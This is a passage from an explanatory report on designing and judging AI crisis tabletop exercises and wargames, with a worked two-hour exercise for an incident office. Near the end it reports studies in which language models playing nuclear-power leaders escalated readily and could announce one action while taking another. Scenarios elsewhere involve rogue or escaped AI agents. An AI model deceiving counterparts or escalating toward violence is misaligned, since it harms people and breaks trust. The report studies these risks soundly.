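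The groups also had no category for people who run AI companies or power networks, although the players repeatedly wanted help from both. The incident office could invite a developer's security chief and a hospital manager, who would know things that officials can only guess, such as who answers the phone at night. Bringing such people together can also build relationships, which *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2024) lists among the aims of the five exercises on AI and elections that the Center held in five American states. Participants in those exercises also supplied some of the threats, which is an easy way to include ones the organiser would not have thought of.

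RAND asked for only light role-play, in which players represented the interests of their assigned post without imitating anyone who had held it. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who would chair such a meeting in reality, and so could press for a decision without breaking character. Heavier role-play is difficult. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

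Who plays each role depends on what the exercise is meant to test. If the incident office's real director plays the director, the exercise tests the person as well as the procedure. A deputy can play the role instead to test whether the procedure works when the director is unavailable.

### What the players know, and when

Each Robot Insurgency run opened with intelligence reports and public information showing that someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and that other countries were reporting similar attacks. An expert briefed the players and answered questions. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume the world was the same as today except for changes described in the scenario. This saves briefing time and stops players from solving the crisis with technology that doesn't exist.

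The organisers withheld the attacker's identity. Withholding a fact makes sense if real officials would not know it at that moment. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that it was realistic to keep participants from knowing for a week.

The second turn revealed the attacker and made the crisis worse. Using two turns let the organisers see both how each group wanted to respond to an unknown attacker and whether players could change course. Someone who had wanted to mobilise against China in the first turn might need China's help in the second. At the end, the facilitator asked the players to judge their earlier decisions with the new facts in mind.

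RAND calls this format the Day After method, and first used it for nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe exercises with more than 200 people from the government, the armed forces, the press and research institutes. Teams of 6 to 12 advised an imaginary president in three steps:

1. On "the day of", a country's nuclear status has changed, and the team writes a memo recommending a response.
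2. On "the day after", somebody has used a nuclear weapon, and the team writes another.
3. On "the day before", the team goes back months or years and recommends policies that would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

The third step is an example of *backcasting*, which means working back from an imagined future to what people should do beforehand. Without it, players tend to leave with a list of things they wish they had. Backcasting makes them ask who would have to build each thing, by when and at what cost. Only some runs of RAND's AI exercises include this step. In two Robot Insurgency runs that did, the players considered fitting shutdown switches to many kinds of connected product. They then had to face the security and civil rights problems the switches would create, and the difficulty of working with all the companies involved.

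Backcasting can also take up most of an exercise. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* adapts assumption-based planning into a tabletop exercise for 12 to 24 people. Participants look back from an imagined future to compare ways of organising a military headquarters. The exercise takes one or two days, plus a preparation session. A government could use a similar exercise to decide whether an incident office should stand alone or sit inside a larger regulator.

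### Who decides what happens

RAND wrote the second turn of Robot Insurgency in advance, so nobody had to judge whether the players' actions worked. The agents spread regardless of what the players recommended in the first turn. The exercise falls short of Bartels's own definition of a game, because the players didn't face the results of their choices.

Before RAND's nuclear exercises, Millot and colleagues considered having one team play the United States and another play a new nuclear power. They chose a fixed script instead because each game might go a different way, making the teams' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. They also rejected a questionnaire, because percentages would have suggested more precision than they could justify. A fixed script lets an organiser compare groups, but it can't show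 that a recommended response would have made things worse.

In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each round, every team secretly chooses two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among the technologies on a prepared chart. The limit on actions forces teams to prioritise. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. A team can keep an action hidden even after it is resolved, and the facilitator then tells that team the result privately. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a session usually lasts about four hours and has 4 to 12 players, and each round covers two years of story time.

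This design suits questions about rivalry, because the rival is another person who is trying to succeed. But much of the story depends on the facilitator's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who ran the games they studied had also helped design Intelligence Rising and could steer the story. The designers built the game mainly to teach players about AI risks, so its results call for more caution than those of an exercise built for research.

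The goals an organiser gives the teams also affect how they behave. Intelligence Rising has victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everyone loses. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* considers whether to include victory conditions in a game for about 50 people. If each faction has its own way to win, players have a reason to sabotage one another even while they try to contain a dangerous AI. Leaving out victory conditions seems more scientific to the designer but less satisfying to play. An organiser who wants to test whether rivals would cooperate should choose the scoring carefully, because it may determine the result.

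Tsunami, another RAND game, is about states dealing with one another. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a way to explore how national leaders might decide to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while also facing economic, military and cultural challenges. In Robot Insurgency, all the players belonged to one government and could only discuss what China might do. A game between states is better for studying how one country's decision changes another's, but the incident office would learn little from it about its own weekend rota.

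The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used opposing teams to test institutions directly. According to the center's *The Democracy Futures Project*, 175 people took part in five exercises in May and June 2024, including former governors, cabinet members, generals and members of Congress from both parties. The organisers imagined that an authoritarian had won the presidency, and based the president's actions on Donald Trump's public statements about a second term. They wanted to know how well the courts, Congress, the states and others could restrain abuses of power.

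About 35 people played in each six-hour session, split into a Red team around the president, a Blue team opposing Red, and a Nonaligned team that included judges. Everyone who played the president was a current or former Republican. Players announced moves and countermoves, overseen by a professional game designer who rolled dice when the odds were unknown.

In one session described by the Brennan Center, the president ordered troops into cities to clear away protesters. The Blue team sued, and the judge dismissed the case. Then a Red-state governor objected, which the organisers hadn't expected. The governor wanted to keep the state's National Guard at home for emergencies, and many of its soldiers were police officers, firefighters and paramedics in civilian life. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a clearer mission and rules on the use of force, and the president fired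 him. The president eventually dropped the plan to call up the whole Guard but still sent soldiers into the cities.

An expert panel could have listed the president's legal powers but would probably have missed the firefighters. Playing against an opposing team can also show when a tactic is too slow. In another session, the Blue team focused mainly on lawsuits, which couldn't keep up with mass deportations, and many participants said afterwards that it had relied on the courts too much. No one had a good answer to what should happen if a president defied a court order.

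The exercises could test the restraints on an authoritarian president, but they assumed that the president would be authoritarian. And when soldiers met protesters, the players largely avoided bloodshed because of lucky dice rolls. With different rolls, the same decisions would have looked reckless. If an important result depends on dice, the organiser should ask the players what they would have done after the opposite roll.

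A smaller exercise can use a simple procedure from *Wargaming for Security Analysis*. A player states an action and argues why it should work, and someone else argues why it might fail. An umpire then decides the outcome, and the facilitator updates the story. If organisers worry that players will distrust the facilitator's rulings, they can have a separate person or group make them, which wargamers call a white cell.

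Language models can also do some of this work. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a system that uses them in designing, playing, adjudicating and analysing open-ended games, and that can respond to any move a player makes. Bartels was more sceptical in the Risk Calculus interview, because people tend to use games for problems they don't understand, and there are few records of similar games for a model to learn from. Models have improved a great deal since then, but organisers still have few real AI crises to check a model's rulings against. A person should therefore review any ruling that decides the result.

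### From notes to playbooks

RAND gave one person in each run the sole job of taking notes. The notetaker recorded the issues players argued about, the capabilities they asked for and the plans they wanted, as well as needs they only implied. For example, if two players spend ten minutes arguing about whether the government could switch off all the delivery robots in a city, they need a list of the robots, even if neither asks for one. Analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes from all four runs and drew up seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

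In every run, for example, players doubted that the United States could shut down the vulnerable machines, and they wanted to know which ones were most at risk. The analysts recorded this as a key issue. Resolving it would require a way to target particular systems and coordinate with the companies that make and operate them, so the analysts listed that as a capability. Using it without catastrophic effects on residents would require a plan, so they added a playbook for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure.

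The most important issue was who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players wanted a fast way to attribute attacks before choosing a response.

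The exercise's design partly determined this result. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so players were bound to ask for it, and a scenario with a rogue AI was likely to prompt requests for weapons against one. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it shows how much harm a wrong guess about the attacker could do.

RAND had also met the problem in 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six exercises from that year, which used the Day After method and a scenario in which Iran was in conflict with the United States and its allies. The study found that the United States might not know when a cyberattack was under way or who was behind it. Players broadly agreed that dramatic measures such as shutting down an infrastructure wouldn't be an effective defence. Players in all four 2025 runs wanted to shut down at least the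 systems most at risk, although they too doubted that the government could do it.

The 2025 players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised could harm everyone who depends on it. The players asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures, so an organiser should treat "no-regret" as a claim to check later, not as a finding.

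Notes should also record disagreements. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly even by destroying dangerous machines, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment that the country needed. Smith and colleagues report that the players never agreed. A summary that recorded only the agreed need for "effective messaging" would have omitted the harder decision about whether to ask civilians to help.

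A wish list doesn't show what matters most, because players can ask for things without giving anything up. RAND's players asked for secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, a private channel to China and much else. An organiser could give each player enough imaginary money for two of the seven capabilities and record the choices. RAND plans a different approach, in which future players may start with the ability to attribute the attack quickly. This would make the exercise a test of alternative conditions, but it will need many runs, because the players differ each time and RAND made small changes to the scenario even during the first four.

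Bartels also points out that in games about how conflicts escalate, the group often reaches a decision that differs from the average of what its members would have decided alone. Notes that record only the group's decision don't show this difference. Asking players to write down their own choices before the discussion takes two minutes and lets the organiser compare those choices with the group's decision.

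Organisers also have to make sure somebody writes up the notes. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising had a form to complete after each game, but only 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied had a completed form. For the rest, they relied largely on memory and on reports they had prepared for some clients.

### Common design errors

*Wargaming for Security Analysis* lists the first five errors in the table. The other three follow from Bartels's advice. The signs are examples of what an observer might notice at the incident office.

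| Error | How it shows during play | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser wants a favoured plan to succeed | The facilitator keeps steering players back to the plan, and the attacker never does anything it can't handle. | Start from a question, and have a critic review the scenario. |
| Players don't fit their roles | The "director" orders a cloud company to cut off a customer, and nobody points out that the director can't. | Match people to roles and brief them on their powers. |
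| The scenario contains too much | Players spend most of the time asking for facts and decide in the last five minutes. | Keep one or two dilemmas and cut the rest. |
| Rulings are weak | Players argue with the umpire, or stop thinking because every action succeeds. | Train the umpire and agree on a procedure beforehand. |
| Nobody has planned the analysis | Notetakers ask each other what to write, and players leave straight after the last turn. | Schedule the debrief and the report before the exercise. |
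| The exercise has too many questions | The facilitator cuts off a useful argument to reach the next item. | Choose the decisions that matter and drop the others. |
| The organiser has copied a familiar format | Players want to propose something new, but the rules have no place for it. | Choose the kind of exercise first and the format afterwards. |
| The group hides individual views | Everyone agrees within a minute of the director speaking. | Collect written decisions before the discussion. |

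An organiser can catch most of these in a rehearsal with colleagues, but the last may not appear until the real director takes part.

Even a good exercise can't answer every question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends using games as one of several tools in a cycle of research on the same problem. For example, if players assume that a hospital can restore its booking system from backups in an hour, the organiser should write that down and ask the hospital to try it.

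### A two-hour exercise for the incident office

Suppose the office wants to know whether its director would act within 48 hours when the attacker's identity is uncertain. It could invite the director, the duty officer, an analyst, a lawyer, a retired judge, a hospital manager and security staff from two developers. The times below are suggestions.

1. **First 15 minutes.** The facilitator describes a Friday evening on which AI agents are disabling a hospital's booking system. The logs suggest that the agents run on developer A's model, but A denies it. The hospital also uses A's model to decide which patients to treat first.
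2. **Next 5 minutes.** Each player writes down what they would do, without talking.
3. **Next 30 minutes.** The players discuss the attack in their roles. The facilitator then asks the director to sign an order or write a refusal, and the notetaker records the reasons and every fact the players lacked.
4. **Next 10 minutes.** The facilitator moves the clock to Sunday evening and reads one of two prepared updates. Both reveal that the agents were running on developer B's model. If the director switched off A's model, the hospital has lost its triage software and the attack has continued. If the director waited, the attack has spread to two more hospitals.
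5. **Next 25 minutes.** The players decide again. The judge says whether the evidence would justify confirming an emergency order.
6. **Next 20 minutes.** Everyone returns to the present and works back from Sunday evening. For each thing they wish they had had, they name who would need to provide it and when that person would have to start.
7. **Last 15 minutes.** The notetaker reads out the decisions, the disagreements and the unanswered questions, and the players correct them before they leave.

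Preparing two updates lets the players' decision affect what happens next, while still allowing the office to compare groups that made the same choice. The office should run the exercise at least twice, with the deputy playing the director the second time.

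## What AI exercises have found and how far to trust them

Organisers have now run enough AI crisis exercises to compare the results. Players often ask for the same few things, such as a faster way to identify an attacker and officials who can check what AI companies tell them. Some of this agreement is evidence about governments, but some arises because similar players faced similar problems.

### The main sets of exercises

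Intelligence Rising, the game about a race to build advanced AI, has the longest record. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, where many people already work on AI risks. Existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, arranged the other 38. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

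RAND ran or helped to run the other exercises, using its Day After format. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of a scenario about a race with China. Six more groups played Cyber Surprise. The players included RAND analysts, outside experts and sometimes former senior security officials, according to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists took part over ten runs. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played by a mix of people that included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

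Serving officials were best represented in the European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

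Two further RAND reports each combine 26 games. One is about a period when governments might lose technical control of AI, along with public trust and economic stability. The other, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, focuses on jobs, taxes and the power of AI companies.

| Exercise | Period | Runs | What the players faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | September 2020 to July 2024 | 43 | Governments and technology companies race to build the most advanced AI. |
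| Two Moonshots | Report published October 2025 | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already done so. |
| Cyber Surprise | 2025 | 6 | A Chinese AI system shuts American spies out of Chinese networks, and cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. |
| Viral Uplift | Report published April 2026 | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and others try to acquire similar weapons. |
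| Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 | 7 | China stirs up American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure. |
| Loss-of-control set | June 2025 to February 2026 | 26 | Five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society. |
| Economic set | April 2025 to May 2026 | 26 | Two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. |
| European exercises | Report published July 2026 | 3 | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks on a large scale. |

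The two sets of 26 games may overlap, so adding them to get 52 could count some games twice. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and cover June 2025 to February 2026. The loss-of-control set also includes Cyber Surprise, which has its own report. A finding that appears in three RAND reports may therefore come from fewer groups of players than a reader would assume.

### What players kept asking for

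Many players struggled to work out who was attacking them. In Societal Warfare, they couldn't easily tell protest from foreign influence, and they had trouble agreeing on a culprit and a response in time to be useful. In Cyber Surprise, the attacks might have come from the Chinese state, an AI system beyond its operators' control, or someone exploiting the confusion. But both scenarios, like the one in Robot Insurgency, themselves left the attacker's identity unclear. In the European scenario, criminals were misusing a known model, and Shamir and colleagues don't list attribution among the issues that dominated the discussion.

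The exercises are weak evidence that attribution would be the hardest part of a real crisis. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that attribution would be hard, because it wasn't scripted for an exercise.

Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials spent time debating whether they were in a crisis when they could have been responding. Nobody had agreed beforehand how many AI-enabled attacks, or how fast an increase, would turn a routine problem into a national emergency. The officials also had a reason to put off deciding, because in the scenario their government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. An agreed threshold would help officials who are unsure, but it would be less effective with a minister who doesn't want to act and can always dispute the count.

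Players in the economic games wanted thresholds too. They feared that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. RAND recommends that legislators approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect once job losses pass a set level.

The dependence on companies is the best supported of the recurring findings, because it came up in very different crises. The European officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's voluntary account of its risks. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge whether an American company had really built AGI while that company was asking them for government support. In Cyber Surprise, players lacked reliable information about both the Chinese system and the progress of comparable American models. The economic games led RAND to recommend that governments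 learn to evaluate the most advanced models without relying on the companies' reports.

In the second half of the European exercise, a freely downloadable competing model appeared, with the same abilities and few safeguards. Any influence the officials had over the first developer was then of little use. An incident office that puts all its effort into good relations with three or four large companies would have the same problem if such a model appeared.

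Players also wanted more playbooks. In Cyber Surprise, they asked for plans to protect critical infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies. RAND's analysts go through the notes looking for playbooks to recommend, and would probably find some after any exercise, so this finding is weak evidence that players need more. It would be more useful to know whether a playbook helps. An organiser could give one to half the groups and compare how long each half takes to decide, including time spent reading it.

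### Results that the rules made likely

Intelligence Rising produced more dramatic results than the RAND exercises. Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it finishing. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one of them cheated. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice to delay deploying their most advanced AI, but no team ever did so because of an imminent safety concern.

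Governments in the game were also slow, and tended to react to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise the players, though real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts. The game therefore shows that players often fail to overcome a problem that the designers built into it.

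The refusal to delay is more surprising, since many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. However, teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so waiting would have meant giving up their chance to win, and they had to live with the results of going ahead for only a few minutes. Running the same game with two extra turns after deployment would be an easy way to find out how much this mattered.

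### Where players disagreed

In Two Moonshots, players split according to what they already believed about AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

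Viral Uplift players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Their recommendations depended on their answers. But they agreed that their most important need was better biological surveillance and early warning, perhaps because early warning is useful whichever side is right. In Europe, officials disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

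An exercise is a good way to find disagreements like these, but it can't settle them. The result may also depend on who was invited. If eight of ten players already think AGI gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, the group will probably recommend racing. An organiser can make this visible by asking players for their views on two or three such questions before play starts, and publishing the answers with the recommendations.

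The same caution applies to what players say about absent countries. In Intelligence Rising, people playing China generally acted more consistently than those playing the United States, and took AI safety at least as seriously. After years of watching this, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning the race, if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, so they are evidence of how British and American players imagine the Chinese government. Most players were more comfortable playing Western roles, and the facilitators point out that a confident performance isn't necessarily accurate.

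### Who chooses the problem and who writes it up

All of these scenarios start with a serious crisis that AI has caused or is about to cause. That is reasonable for an exercise about crises, but it means that the 43 games can't show how likely such a crisis is, and more games wouldn't change that. People who accept an invitation to spend two hours on AGI probably also take it more seriously than those who decline. Most Intelligence Rising players came by word of mouth, through people already interested in AI risk.

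The organisers also decide what counts as a finding. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who had also helped to design it, took some precautions when they wrote up their lessons. A colleague who hadn't facilitated any of the games led the review, and each facilitator listed lessons separately before they compared lists. But the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years, so similarities between their lists are not independent confirmation.

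RAND's notetakers fill in a standard form. For the economic set, an internal AI tool then combined the notes, and people reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can spot a false sentence in a summary but is less likely to notice that it omits an objection raised in only one game. To check for such omissions, two people who weren't at the games could each read the raw notes from five of them, write down the main points, and only then look at the tool's version.

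Who funded the exercises matters less than any of this. Gifts from Good Ventures, Longview, Coefficient Giving and others helped to pay for the loss-of-control set. Several of these donors also fund work on catastrophic AI risks. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. It paid for the economic and Societal Warfare games itself.

The games that RAND has written up may also differ from the rest. RAND says it has run hundreds, but the RAND exercises in the table and the four runs of Robot Insurgency total at most 88, counting overlapping games twice. The others may have had similar results, and many were perhaps for training, but a reader of the reports can't assume so.

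Girven, who has co-written several of the RAND reports, calls the exercises "a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy". They record how people reasoned when RAND gave them a particular problem, but they don't establish whether a real National Security Council would reason the same way.

### Whether playing changes anything

These exercises had no control groups. If players leave an exercise recommending early warning systems, they may have held that view when they arrived, or may have reached it just by reading the scenario. A simple comparison would be to randomly assign invitees to either the exercise or a written briefing, and ask both groups the same questions before, immediately afterwards and six months later.

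The evidence that exercises change beliefs is much weaker. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought the game could change players' beliefs a great deal. They reported that players came to treat rapid, transformative AI as a real possibility and became humbler about plans that other people could wreck. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way in 2024. RAND's summaries describe what players said and recommended, but include no measure of whether anyone later made a different decision at work.

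Wargames can be run as experiments, though. In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of a nuclear crisis game played by 580 people. They varied whether a team's own nuclear command system was open to cyberattack and whether the team had a way to attack the enemy's. Confidence in their own cyber weapon encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being vulnerable, which did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first.

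This gives some support to a result from RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, where many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Faster, Please! reports that several players described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". The exercise couldn't show that the shrinking access caused the aggression, because every group faced it. The larger experiment at least compared teams with and without a cyber weapon.

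Testing a rule this way takes many groups. Suppose the incident office runs its two-hour exercise 20 times, ten with a new rule that lets victims report directly and ten with the old rule. The director decides in time in eight of the ten runs under the new rule and five of the ten under the old one. If the rule made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear about 35 per cent of the time. With eight players in each group, the office would already have used 160 people. Small experiments can detect only very large effects, which is one reason most organisers settle for lists of issues.

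### The outages of November 2026

Some of what exercises suggest can be checked against real events. From 12 to 17 November 2026, an unusual number of large computer systems failed. Microsoft's email and office software went down worldwide. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments, and then Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages on Tuesday 17 November.

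TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan, which found that the week's run of outages was probably the worst since August 2013. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI agents weren't responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government's judgement was early, since officials spoke within days and some organisations had not yet identified a cause, but it gave nobody a reason to retaliate or switch anything off.

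From outside, the week looked much like the start of Cyber Surprise, in which banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies all come under attack within days. But in Cyber Surprise, as in Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, there really was an attack. Players who go through several such exercises learn to assume that a cluster of failures means an enemy. The security specialist Findlay Whitelaw told TechRadar that timing alone doesn't establish a common cause. Many services depend on the same few cloud, identity and payment platforms, so one ordinary fault can look like many.

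An organiser should therefore sometimes write a scenario with no attacker. In the incident office's version, the office receives hundreds of reports over a weekend blaming the same popular model, but the model is not the cause. The right decision is to refuse in writing to take it offline, and the exercise would show whether the director could sign that refusal while ministers and journalists were demanding action.

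The outages were also indirectly connected with AI. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after this work, and that this had happened at the NSA. The AI tools worked as intended and nobody attacked anything, but an important network still went down because people had to patch it in a hurry. None of the exercises in the table was built around this kind of failure, so someone listing failure modes from them alone would probably have missed it.

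### What AI companies rehearse in private

AI companies run exercises too, but outsiders know little about them. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (full story in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

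According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Companies ordinarily want this kind of influence, and they know more about their models than Congress does, but it gives them an interest in how the exercises turn out. The planners expect that any attempt to shut AI down would be difficult, because Congress lacks expertise, the economy depends on AI investment, and anyone can already download capable models. All three points may be correct, but they are also points a company would like Congress to hear.

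The important questions for the incident office are more practical. It needs to know who at a developer can switch a model off in the middle of the night, and how long the developer would take to notice that its agents had escaped. Axios describes the political side of the planning but does not report the number of runs, the players, or any results that would answer either question. To find out, a government could ask to send an observer to an exercise. A company might reasonably fear that its mistakes in an exercise would be used in a lawsuit, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the observer may write down.

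### AI systems as players

AI models are easier to assemble for an exercise than busy officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model could announce one action and take another. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent saw only the resulting action.

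The models escalated readily. At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents escalated two very aggressive choices by GPT-5.2 to that level. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, even when losing badly.

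The models' behaviour also changed with the situation. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the storylines also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme, and that the companies' best models might have played differently.

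Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful in the same game. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to small changes in how the scenario was presented. Payne concludes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

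A larger study suggests that the format matters as much as the model. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions. They varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's were threats. This study and Payne's give very different impressions of how dangerous the models are, but their figures aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to make a threat and an opponent who may provoke it.

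The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect a real difference in North Korea's position or just what people have written about it, and the study can't show which.

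So an organiser can't just replace the officials with models. A thousand runs of one model share the same training and the same blind spots, so they can't stand in for a thousand different officials. A real director might hesitate because they have a career to protect or remember being blamed for a false alarm, and a model has neither reason. If the incident office's real deputy doesn't know that deputies can sign an order, a simulated deputy won't reveal that gap.

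AI players are still useful for testing a scenario before inviting anyone. An organiser can run it 50 times overnight to find dead ends and missing facts. AI players are also the right choice when the real actor would be an AI system, such as a group of escaped agents, or a rival government taking advice from an AI system. In those cases the organiser should use the models that would be involved, because results from last year's models may no longer hold.

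Models can also act as umpires, as in the Snow Globe system. Human umpires aren't perfectly consistent either. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes differed over how to resolve the same kind of move, such as a government's attempt to nationalise a company. A fair test would give the model 20 moves from old games, each worded five different ways, and give the same moves to two experienced umpires separately. If the model's rulings on the same move differ more often than the two umpires disagree with each other, it isn't ready to decide anything important. Passing would show that the model is consistent, but not that its rulings are correct.

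## Testing a policy across many computed futures

The incident office would need dozens of exercises to learn whether one new rule speeds up its decisions. A computer model can test the same rule on thousands of simulated incidents in an afternoon. The model leaves out most of what people do in a crisis, but it can include combinations of conditions that nobody would think to write into an exercise scenario.

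The best-known way to test a policy across many computed futures is *robust decision making*, which RAND researchers developed for problems of deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts settle on a best estimate of the future and then choose the policy that suits it. That works well if the estimate is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or choose a policy that fails because the forecast was wrong. Robust decision making starts with a policy and searches for the futures in which it fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method as a combination of decision analysis, scenarios, exploratory computer models and assumption-based planning.

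### The steps of robust decision making

Before anyone computes anything, the people involved in the decision agree on four lists. For the incident office, they might begin like this:

- **Uncertainties** are things the office can't control, such as how fast an attack grows, how many reports are false and how long a court takes to answer.
- **Policy levers** are things it can change, such as who may sign an order, what the order can require and how many people work at weekends.
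- **Relationships** are the rules that connect actions to results. If harm doubles every 12 hours and an order takes 48 hours, the harm grows 16-fold before the model stops. If harm doubles every 6 hours, it grows 256-fold.
- **Measures of success** might include the number of patients whose treatment the attack delays, and the hours of service that hospitals lose because of a mistaken order.

The analysis then has five steps.

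1. Give each uncertainty a range instead of a single value. The doubling time might be anywhere from one hour to four days.
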